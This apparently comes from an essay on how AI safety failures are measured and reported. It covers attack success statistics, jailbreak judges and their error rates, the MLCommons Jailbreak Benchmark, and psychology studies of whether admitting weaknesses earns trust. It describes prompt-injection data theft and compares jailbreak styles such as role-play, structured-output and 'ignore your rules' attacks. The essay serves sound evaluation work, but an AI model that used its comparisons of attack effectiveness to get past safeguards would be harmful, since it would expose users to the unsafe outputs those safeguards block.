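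Neither of the two papers just described fits that pattern well. Mohanty and colleagues admitted that a simple change to the attack removed all of their defence's benefit. Google admitted that one attack on its newly trained model succeeded 94.6% of the time. It is hard to think of a much larger fault that they could have been hiding in the settings they tested. However, these papers are known for publishing failures, so we can infer little from them about how often other authors disclose minor problems and omit serious ones.

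Both systems may also have weaknesses that the published results don't show. Shi and colleagues tested other tools and goals, including unauthorised financial transactions, but published detailed results only for stealing information through email and calendars. They say these results are representative of the wider tests, but readers cannot check this. Mohanty and colleagues name several attacks they have not tried, including one that needs only a single planted document. Their omission is easier to interpret because readers know that no results exist.

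Companies could also make a large fault look small by grading it leniently, then truthfully announce that testers had found only minor problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers judge the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and that a flaw one company puts in its top category might be of little concern to another. Independent experts would have to grade the same jailbreaks and compare their grades with the developers' to establish how common lenient grading is. Researchers could similarly test the suspicion about papers by re-testing defences from authors who admitted failures and authors who did not, then comparing how much each group had left out.

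Authors and readers can also overstate failures. Samuel Bowman, a language model researcher, warned in 2021 that this misleads people too. He was concerned about researchers who try to counter hype by citing the failures of weak or outdated systems as if they applied to the best current ones. Someone who quoted Gemini 2.0's 100% result as evidence about later versions would make this mistake.

Google's 94.6% figure for Gemini 2.5 is just as easy to misuse. It applies to the most effective text from one attack method, aimed at one kind of information through one tool. In every test, the model had already retrieved the attacker's text, and the public product's other safeguards were off. It would therefore be wrong to report that Gemini leaks passport numbers 95% of the time.

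TriShieldRAG's failure could similarly lead readers to give up on layered defences. Mohanty and colleagues conclude only that layers need to rely on different evidence to protect against each other's mistakes. They point to RobustRAG, a defence that gets a separate answer from each retrieved passage before combining the answers, so that one false passage cannot influence how the system reads the others.

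## What must a failure report contain to be informative?

Readers can use Google's 94.6% sensibly because Shi and colleagues stated which model, tool and attack method it came from. Authors who leave out such details can mislead readers even if they measured everything correctly. Most of these details fit in a sentence or a small table, and each prevents a particular mistake.

### The system, the attempts and the attacker

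A failure report should give the system's exact version and settings, not just its name, because small differences in set-up can look like the effect of a defence. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. They counted a request as a success if any of many tries worked. The attack succeeded on 71% of requests when they stored the model's internal numbers at reduced precision, 85% when they used a popular software library's default conversation format, and 47% when they left out the model's standing instructions.

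Readers also need the number of attempts. Suppose the invented team improves its filter and then sees no successes in 300 independent attempts. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 attempts failing would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper bound. Beyer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method, which puts the bound at 1.2%. At a 1% rate, attackers who made a million attempts would still succeed about 10,000 times.

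A small test can miss a much higher success rate. Some papers that Beyer and colleagues list used as few as 40 prompts, and 40 failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. The attempts must also be independent. If the team's 300 prompts were 300 wordings of one trick, their failure would be little evidence about whether other tricks work.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate per request. With a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once. Readers need both figures, because they may think the attack is hardly worth worrying about if they see only the 2%, or that it usually works the first time if they see only the 64%.

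This calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of success. The average would also be 2% if one request in fifty always succeeded and the rest never did, but then 50 attempts per request would still succeed on only 2% of requests. Authors can show how success is distributed by publishing how many attempts succeeded on each request. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this distribution when they varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success.

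Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack was scored on a response chosen from 392 for each request, and the older one on a single response. In another experiment, they sent undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. Other researchers had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and requests. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of these methods' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

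The number of attempts is only part of an attacker's budget. According to Beyer and colleagues, one well-known attack runs its target model 256,000 times by default while searching for a single prompt, whereas another needs at most 60 replies from the target and 60 from a second model that writes the attacks. Authors usually report only the settings that gave the highest success rate, so readers cannot tell whether a much smaller search would have done nearly as well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a more useful measure, the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking each model. A company could use that figure to judge whether anyone with an account could exploit a weakness or only a well-funded group could.

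How often a defence fails can also depend on what the attacker knows about it. In the re-test by Nasr and colleagues, for example, the defence MELON failed more often when the attack took account of how MELON worked. Authors who test only against attackers who don't know how the defence works should say so.

### Categories and false alarms

An average can hide a category in which the filter fails badly. Suppose the invented team's 200 requests fall into ten categories of 20, with 100 disguised prompts in each category. If two prompts succeed in each of nine categories and 42 succeed in the fraud category, the total is 60 and the attack success rate is still 6%. A bank that installed the filter because of the 6% rate would find that it fails on 42% of disguised fraud prompts.

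The average also depends on how many prompts the team wrote for each category. If half the prompts had concerned fraud, the same filter would have had an attack success rate of 22%. Readers who have the results for each category can work out an average for the kinds of request they expect. They also need the counts, because two successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

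Authors should report false alarms alongside misses so that readers don't mistake a stricter filter for a better one. The team's next version might miss 75 harmful prompts instead of 150, but block one harmless request in ten instead of one in a hundred. Many customers would prefer the old version. Beyer and colleagues found that papers on defences often test whether a model has kept its general abilities but not whether it now refuses harmless requests.

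The harmless requests have to be difficult, such as a question about stabbing a balloon to pop it, because almost any filter will allow a request for a cake recipe. They also have to be plainly harmless. Some of the larger public collections include requests that a model might reasonably refuse, such as one for an email resembling a phishing attempt, supposedly so the user can learn the warning signs. If a filter blocks that request, readers can't be sure it made a mistake.

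### The judge's errors

If authors publish how often their judge errs, readers can estimate the true failure rate from the reported one. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

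true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity and flags 12% of responses, the true rate of harmful responses is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.90, or about 7.8%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 78 are harmful, and the judge flags 74 of them along with 46 of the 922 harmless ones. More than a third of the flagged responses are therefore harmless, even though the judge classifies 95% of responses correctly.

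This judge produces more false alarms than misses when fewer than half the responses are harmful, and the reverse when more than half are. It therefore overstates how often a fairly safe system gives harmful responses and understates how often a very unsafe one does, so the difference between them appears smaller than it is.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the team must estimate the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample. If the team had labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the method Lee and colleagues recommend would give a range of about 1% to 12% for the true rate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small size of the labelled sample. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the range with the same 1,000 test responses would be about 5.5% to 10%.

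The labelled responses also need to resemble the ones in the test. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises authors to justify using one set of error rates for several models. It also warns that a small remaining error can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

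Different kinds of judge can make opposite errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a classifier trained for the task and three general chat models. The classifier found 97.4% of harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. The chat models were about as precise or more so, but found only between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. When Gao added harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text, the chat models reversed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time.

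Using several judges does not necessarily help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Authors who report that three judges agreed still need to compare the judges' verdicts with human ones.

A judge's false alarms also add up over many attempts, as Beyer and colleagues point out. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, an attacker who makes 50 attempts per request will appear to succeed on about 64% of requests, even against a system that never fails. They suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. This takes modest work, but researchers testing attacks with thousands of tries would do better to check every success they intend to count.

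### Exclusions and the choice of cases

Authors should also say which attempts they threw away. The judge might be unable to read 50 of the invented team's 1,000 responses because they are in a strange format. If the team drops them, it will report 60 successes in 950 attempts, or 6.3%. If all 50 were harmful, the true figure would be 11%.

Some lost attempts are harder to notice. In a small test in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), the attacking model sometimes refused to write an attack. All three turns lost this way were against Gemini, which made Gemini look more resistant than it may have been.

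The choice of test requests can change the result even if the system stays the same. People who build a filter tend to think of attacks they designed it to stop, while a hired tester may try only the hardest ones. Readers need to know who wrote or selected the requests, by what rule, and whether anyone had already seen how the system responded to them. Otherwise, they may blame a model for a badly chosen test. This is a risk with the 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed. Models failed on these requests between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack, and at least 80% of the time in some categories, including one that contained a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

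### MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report most of these items and several faults in their own benchmark. It succeeds a 2025 draft by Goel and colleagues, and unlike that draft, they name the systems they tested. All eight are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three have up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and five are larger. They chose the models by a fixed rule, which was to start with the most downloaded on a particular hosting service and take at most one per company in each size class. They selected ten, but two became unavailable before the test was complete.

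The team selected 264 requests, called seed prompts, with 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. It sent each request to every system in plain form to establish a baseline, then sent disguised versions. It built twelve attacks from published research and other people's reports, and scored eleven of them. Every attack consisted of a single text message. (The team withheld the prompts and the names of the attacks.)

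The judge is a set of language models that first checks for a refusal and decodes the response if necessary. It then gives separate scores for whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. For nine of the eleven kinds of harm, a response counts as unsafe if it gets the top score on either scale. An answer can therefore count as a failure for excusing a crime, even if it would not help anyone commit one.

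Across all eight systems, the share of responses judged unsafe rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. The team calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The table gives the results for some kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
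| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The two kinds of harm with the lowest baselines had the largest gaps. Maple and colleagues suggest that systems have learned to refuse such requests when they are stated plainly, so an attack has more refusals to get past. However, each baseline is based on only 192 responses, 24 from each of eight systems, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three responses.

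The average gap across all eight models was 7.57 points, but the three smaller models averaged about 21, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. The headline result therefore describes neither group well. The smaller models' average also depends on how the team divided the groups. Gemma 4 31B is at the boundary, and the team counted it as large. Its gap was negative, so counting it as small would lower that average from about 21 points to below 16.

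Role-play and template attacks had the highest average rate of unsafe responses, 35.7%, followed by attacks that ask for an answer inside a fixed structure, at 32.8%. Attacks that encode a request, alter its characters or order the model to ignore its rules had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate with no attack.

### The faults its authors disclosed

The team dropped the twelfth attack because the judge could not score it properly. It was the only deceptive-framing attack, so the benchmark has no result for that category. If all twelve attacks had equal weight, including this one could have put the overall rate under attack anywhere between 17.1% and 25.4%. Readers can still use the results for the other eleven, as long as they do not assume that the missing attack was harmless.

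The team tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, a model they had also used to help build one of the attacks. They had a rule against this, but the model was listed under slightly different names in the two roles, and nobody noticed until after the test. Maple and colleagues calculate that removing the affected attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate by less than ten points, without changing its grade, and would lower the average rate across eight systems by less than 1.3 points. Their calculation covers only that attack, but Qwen was also one of three models on which the team compared settings for the attacks in general, so other attacks may also have been unusually effective against it.

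Three systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning the judge found fewer unsafe responses with attacks than without. A system may have recognised a familiar jailbreak and refused it, failed to understand the disguised request, or answered in a form the judge could not decode. Maple and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation applies. Buyers should therefore not treat a negative gap as evidence that a model resists attacks.

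The way the team selected requests may also have made the gaps smaller. It kept a request only if the judge had flagged responses from at least two of twelve systems, then preferred requests that most systems had answered safely. This ensured that the requests could produce unsafe responses, but it also excluded requests that every system refused in plain form. The 11.08% baseline therefore depends partly on the selection, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the requests are not a random sample of each kind of harm.

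The judge's errors are much more serious. It missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The team says this was the best balance among the candidates it tested, and that it preferred false alarms to misses. The false-alarm rate is higher than that of the judge in the 2025 draft, but the two judges were tested on different sets of responses, so we cannot conclude that the new one is worse.

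These error rates come from 859 responses that people labelled. Nine reviewers each labelled the same 40 and agreed closely on which were unsafe, with an agreement score of 0.88. A single reviewer labelled the other 819. If that reviewer was too lenient, some of the judge's false alarms were correct decisions. The labelled set also contained only 15 different requests and no examples of two attacks that the team added later. The team used the same set to choose the judge, so the judge may look better than it would on new responses.

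### What the results can still support

The published error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones must flag at least 37.9% of any large collection, but this judge flagged only 18.65% of the responses under attack. The correction formula therefore gives an impossible true rate of about minus 42%. The labelled set probably contained more difficult cases than the full test, where many responses were likely plain refusals that the judge could easily recognise.

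As a result, nobody can correct the 18.65%, and it could be far from the true rate. Maple and colleagues say that readers should not treat the absolute rates as precise. Given how they describe the judge, that warning should also cover the size of the increase, which depends on errors they did not measure separately.

To see why, suppose the miss rate stays at 16.4% and the judge wrongly flags 8% of safe responses both with and without attacks. The reported rates of 11.08% and 18.65% then correspond to true rates of about 4% without attacks and 14% with them. If the judge instead wrongly flags 15% of safe responses to attacks, the same reported rates correspond to true rates of about 4% and 5%. The second case is quite possible, since Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are harder to judge.

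The ranking of attacks has a similar weakness. Role-play often produces stories and the structured attacks produce unusual formats, both of which Maple and colleagues say are difficult for the judge. The gap between roughly 33–36% and 12–15% is large enough that some of it is probably real, but someone would have to label responses from each type of attack to find out how much.

Maple and colleagues argue, as Goel and colleagues did before them, that the judge is stable enough for relative grades, which are based on each system's unsafe rate divided by that of the reference system. This division removes only part of the judge's error, even if the judge treats every system alike. If the reference system's true rate is 5% and another's is 20%, the second fails four times as often and should get the lowest grade, "poor", which starts at three times the reference rate. A judge that misses 16.4%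 of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would report rates of about 14% and 25%. The second system would still rank as less safe, but the ratio would fall to 1.8 and its grade would be "fair".

The benchmark shows that some attacks work, since human reviewers found unsafe responses among those they labelled. It also provides some evidence that the smaller models were more vulnerable, though Maple and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The gap was 19.8 points in the 2025 draft, but the systems, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since then, so the benchmark does not show that models have become safer.

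Readers can roughly bound the effects of two faults the team disclosed, the overlap with Qwen and the missing attack. The judge's errors, which were estimated mostly from one person's labels, leave both the level of failure and the size of the increase uncertain. The team plans to have more people check the labels and to build a new judge for the next version. Until then, a company choosing between these models would learn more by labelling a few hundred of their responses itself than by comparing their grades.

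### What a complete report leaves out

Even a report with every item in this section would cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed tested only kinds of failure that researchers already understood. Maple and colleagues' results likewise don't cover attacks spread over a long conversation, attacks hidden in images, or systems that can use tools.

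Readers also cannot learn from a benchmark alone how often a system will fail in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues combined one model's refusal rates with how often each type of request appeared in a collection of real conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. From these figures, they estimated about one failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate and toxicity. These estimates would be much too low for a system that many people were deliberately attacking, and readers cannot learn from any benchmark how many people will do so.

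A failure rate does not show how much damage a failure would do, either. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. That is a sensible way to test whether safeguards hold, but it cannot show whether an attacker gained anything beyond what a web search would have provided.

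Finally, the system may have changed since the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice. Someone who reads about a failure in a commercial chatbot may be using a version that no longer has it, or one with a new weakness that nobody has tested for.

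## Do readers trust authors more when they admit weaknesses?

When Maple and colleagues published their judge's error rates, they gave readers a reason to doubt the benchmark's results. They may also have given readers a reason to trust the team, since few people disclose that their own judge is unreliable. A reader can believe that the team is honest and competent without believing the failure rates it reports.

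Psychologists have studied how people react to admissions of weakness, mostly by scientists, trial witnesses, advertisers and statistics offices. Benchmark authors can use these results only if they distinguish trust in the author from belief in the claim.

### Scientists whose findings fail

*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) measured both reactions in 4,786 American adults. Participants read that Researcher X had published an interesting result. They rated X's ability, X's ethics and the chance that the result was true, then rated all three again after reading each of eight ways the story might continue. The table shows how far the ratings moved after four of these, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. Psychologists usually call a change of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

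| What happened next | X's ability | X's ethics | Belief in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study successfully | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| X repeated it without success and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 | fell |
| X repeated it without success and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 | fell |
| X moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

Publishing the failure raised X's perceived ability as much as another researcher's success did, and raised X's perceived ethics more, even though people believed the result less. X's reputation also improved when another researcher's attempt failed and X either agreed that the result might be wrong or ran a new study to find out why. Running the new study also made people believe the original result slightly more, although they did not know how the study had turned out. A team that announces an investigation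 into its filter's misses might gain the same undeserved credibility.

Smaller groups of 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers gave similar ratings. However, participants knew nothing else about X and rated one sequel after another, so they could easily tell which behaviour deserved praise. Their ratings may show how they think people should judge scientists, not how people always do. Ebersole and colleagues also asked the researchers to compare a scientist who produces boring but certain results with one who produces exciting but uncertain ones. Most considered the first a better and more ethical scientist, but thought the second much more likely to get and keep a job.

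In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) gave each of 281 published scientists a single scenario, so participants did not compare an admission and a denial side by side. In the scenario, an independent laboratory failed twice to repeat a finding and blogged that it was probably a fluke. The original scientist then posted either that the finding looked wrong or that it was still real. Participants rated the damage to the scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. Those judging another scientist gave an average of 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after a denial, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The largest difference was in how they viewed the original study, including whether they suspected questionable methods. The admission made little difference to social questions, such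 as whether they would want to work with the scientist.

Other participants imagined that the failed finding was their own. They expected an average rating of 2.87, while those judging someone else gave 2.24. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the harm from a failed replication. But the first group predicted what "other scientists" would think, while the second reported what they themselves would think, so the difference may instead show that people believe they are more forgiving than their colleagues. The participants had also volunteered for a survey about replication, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most scientists.

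### Admission compared with silence

Researchers releasing a new benchmark can often stay silent about its weaknesses, unlike a scientist whose finding has publicly failed, so they need to know how admitting weaknesses compares with saying nothing. The second of two experiments in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested this. Participants read an invented interview in which a psychologist described an earlier study of his. Depending on the version, he then called the findings definite, called them preliminary and said he had doubts, or did not comment on their reliability. The table gives the average ratings from 288 participants on a six-point scale, where higher is better.

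| Rating | Claimed certainty | Made no comment | Admitted doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

In their first experiment, with 337 participants, Altenmüller and colleagues compared admitting a study's weaknesses only with claiming it had none. Admission raised ratings of integrity and goodwill, probably because the alternative sounded arrogant. In the second experiment, a psychologist who claimed certainty did worst on every measure, but one who admitted doubts did not do significantly better than one who made no comment. Neither experiment measured whether people still believed the criticised finding, so the results are evidence only about trust in the scientist.

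If these results apply to safety papers, the invented team would lose trust by calling its filter unbreakable, but gain little by listing the filter's misses instead of leaving them out. We would expect roughly this from the laboratory game by Jin and colleagues, in which many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who stayed silent.

People seem to mind silence more when they know there is something to admit. In five later experiments with 2,420 participants, scientists who admitted their findings were wrong earned more trust than those who refused to admit it or did not comment. These participants presumably knew of the problem, whereas readers of the interview had no reason to suspect one.

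Readers' trust also depends on the kind of fault admitted. Altenmüller and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme in which a science blogger admitted an error. Readers then thought the blogger more honest and well-meaning, but less expert. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that the blogger seemed to have made a careless mistake, whereas the psychologist in their first experiment said he had since learned better methods. Maple and colleagues admitted both sorts of fault. Their judge was imperfect, as is every team's in the field, but testing a model that had helped to build an attack looks like an oversight. The second admission could therefore reduce trust in the team more, even though the judge's errors do far more damage to the results.

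Readers also respond to promises. Altenmüller and colleagues had another psychologist say whether he would adopt reforms such as publishing his data. The credibility of his future research averaged 4.31 if he said he would, 3.76 if he was undecided and 3.46 if he refused. In the first experiment, promising to adopt "some" reforms worked as well as promising to adopt "many". A developer might likewise gain as much credibility by promising a small repair as by promising a large one.

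Similarly, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found across five studies with 2,034 participants that people had more trust in scientists who seemed generally intellectually humble, including when the experimenters varied how the scientist was described. But sounding humble is easier than publishing a miss rate, and readers who trust authors for their tone may not notice that the rate is missing.

### Admitting a fault before someone else reveals it

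Trial lawyers sometimes raise damaging evidence about their own side before their opponents can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested it on college students acting as jurors. In an assault trial with 257 students, some heard a damaging fact about the defendant from the prosecutor, some heard it from the defence lawyer first and then from the prosecutor, and some never heard it. In a negligence trial with 148 students, an important witness either revealed a damaging fact about himself or had it revealed by the opposing lawyer. In both trials, the evidence did significantly less damage when the side it hurt raised it first. The analysis suggested that the early admission worked by making that side more credible.

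Comparing admitting a fault with having a critic reveal it suits authors who expect a critic to find the fault anyway. Suppose a team would lose 10 points of readers' trust if a critic revealed a fault, 4 if the team admitted it, and none if it never came out. Admitting the fault would protect the team's reputation only if the chance of discovery were above 40%. Few researchers re-test published defences, so a team that publishes an obscure paper may reasonably put the chance much lower, but a company whose model attracts thousands of attackers cannot.

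It is also doubtful that a tactic that works on jurors helps them judge well. In later mock trials, jurors who heard the bad news from the defence reinterpreted it as less damaging. But a benchmark grader's false alarms distort the results just as much whoever reports them. If readers discount the false alarms because the authors disclosed them, the admission improves the authors' reputation but leaves readers with a worse understanding of the results.

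In the same mock trials, stealing thunder stopped working once the opposing lawyer told jurors about the tactic. A rival company could try the same thing by calling a developer's published admission of failure a public relations exercise.

### Admitting a fault and answering it

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it gives only the points in its favour, and two-sided if it also mentions points against, whether or not it answers them. The best-known meta-analysis, by Daniel O'Keefe in 1999, covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to the blog post *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, messages that raised an objection and answered it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones. Messages that left the objection unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided ones and no more credible. *Testing a model of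 message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had found the same order of persuasiveness across 17 messages.

An author who wants to persuade should therefore follow an admission with a reply. Google followed its worst result for Gemini 2.5 with a warning instruction that stopped most of the attacks. But a reply can be persuasive without being adequate. Google itself says the instruction may be hard to use in a real product, and the MLCommons teams' appeal to relative grades only partly answers doubts about their judges. Someone reading a safety report needs to check whether the reply works, and the persuasion experiments give no reason to think that readers will.

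Of these fields, advertising is the closest to a company describing its own product, and its results are different. Researchers have often found that adverts are more credible when they admit a weakness, but some have also found that people become less willing to buy. For adverts that answered the objection they raised, O'Keefe found no significant difference in credibility or persuasiveness, though few studies had tested this. Researchers often cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend for the gain in credibility, but O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) left it out of their review, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, because it had counted several results from the same participants separately.

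O'Keefe and Hoeken's review also suggests that authors should expect little persuasive benefit from admitting weaknesses. It covers 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to present one side of an argument or both. The typical difference in persuasiveness between options was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a correlation of 0.10). For 28 of the 30 choices, the effect in a new study could plausibly go in either direction.

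### Stating error rates and ranges

Many of the weaknesses a benchmark team has to admit are numerical, such as a margin of error or a judge's miss rate. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether people trust a figure less when it comes with a statement of uncertainty. In four online experiments, 4,249 participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only an estimate. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined effects, in standard deviations, compared with the estimate alone.

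| Effect on | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People who saw the range understood that the number was uncertain, but their trust in whoever produced it barely changed. The vague sentence reduced trust in both the number and its source more than the range did. A team that writes "our judge is imperfect" may therefore lose more trust than one that publishes the judge's miss and false-alarm rates, and it gives readers less information.

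Van der Bles and colleagues then ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and others added that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. The range made no significant difference to trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). A range lowered trust in the number slightly or not at all, and had no effect on trust in the source.

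These averages may hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A safety team's readers could split similarly if specialists expect a margin of error and some customers see it as an excuse.

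People also seem to pay little attention to how wide a range is. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and participants did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain. They had no context for judging whether a range was wide. The same could happen with a failure rate corrected for the judge's errors, whose range can be wide if people have labelled only a few responses. A range doesn't inform readers if they react the same way whether it is wide or narrow, so authors should explain which decisions a wide range rules out.

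Official statisticians also start with an advantage in trust. The BBC readers rated them 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and readers have little reason to think a statistics office profits from the unemployment figures it publishes. A company's readers are likely to be more suspicious, and a failure rate is worse news than a margin of error.

### Citations after a retraction

Participants in an experiment lose nothing by giving a generous rating. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied whose work scientists choose to cite. They examined 667 retracted papers and 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by the same authors. They compared each paper with others from the same field and year that had been cited at a similar rate before the retraction.

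As in Ebersole and colleagues' survey, admitting a problem appeared to protect the scientist but not the claim. When somebody else had reported the problem, the authors' earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations a year, and 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported it themselves, their earlier papers showed no significant loss. Five or more years later, the retracted papers' annual citations were down by 86.2% if the authors had reported the problem and by 81.5% if they had not.

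The loss to an author's other work is larger than it seems from the 6.9% figure, because authors in the sample had about 26 earlier papers on average. Together, those papers lost about 2.4 citations a year, close to the 2.9 lost by the retracted paper.

Self-reporting may not have prevented the loss. Only about a fifth of all retractions were self-reported, and Lu and colleagues note that these may have involved more innocent errors. Authors who fabricate data are unlikely to report themselves. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare equally serious errors, some self-reported and some found by others. A benchmark team that admits a coding mistake should therefore not assume that reporting it first will protect its other papers.

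Retraction does not stop people from relying on a claim either. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of others and found that retraction reduced citations by only about 60% over the following five years. If scientists keep citing work that a journal has withdrawn, a caveat in the appendix of a safety paper will not reach everyone who has seen its headline figure.

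### Reviewers, buyers and regulators

The first readers who matter to academic authors are peer reviewers, who can reject a paper for a weakness its authors volunteered. Conference organisers have tried to prevent this. In its checklist guidance, NeurIPS acknowledges that authors may fear being honest and promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology, requires a limitations section in papers submitted through its reviewing system and tells reviewers not to simply copy those limitations into their reasons to reject.

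These rules are hard to enforce, because some limitations are good reasons to reject a paper. A reviewer who reads that a defence fails against adaptive attacks learns about the defence as well as the authors' honesty. Organisers could test whether reviewers comply by sending a paper to two randomly chosen groups, one with the limitations section and one without. Until then, authors can only weigh the organisers' assurances against the views of the psychologists in Ebersole and colleagues' survey who expected exciting results to win jobs.

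Buyers have to choose between products. Suppose the invented team reports that static attacks succeed 6% of the time and adaptive ones 90%, while a rival reports only a 2% success rate for static attacks. A buyer might consider the team more honest and still choose the rival's filter. This would count as a success for candour in the experiments on scientists, because participants gave their opinion of one person rather than choosing between two products. The advertising studies are a better guide because they measured both credibility and willingness to buy, which sometimes moved in opposite directions.

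The scientists in these experiments were also admitting past mistakes, usually in studies that posed no danger to anyone. A team that publishes what its filter misses is describing a fault that may still expose users to harm. Customers can reasonably leave even if they admire the team. A regulator has even less reason to rely on its opinion of the authors, because an honest company's product can be as dangerous as a dishonest one's.

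However, one-off experiments may understate the value of candour among specialists. Someone who re-tests defences reads many papers by the same teams and learns whose figures hold up. Participants who read one invented interview with a psychologist have no such history and never find out whether the psychologist was right.

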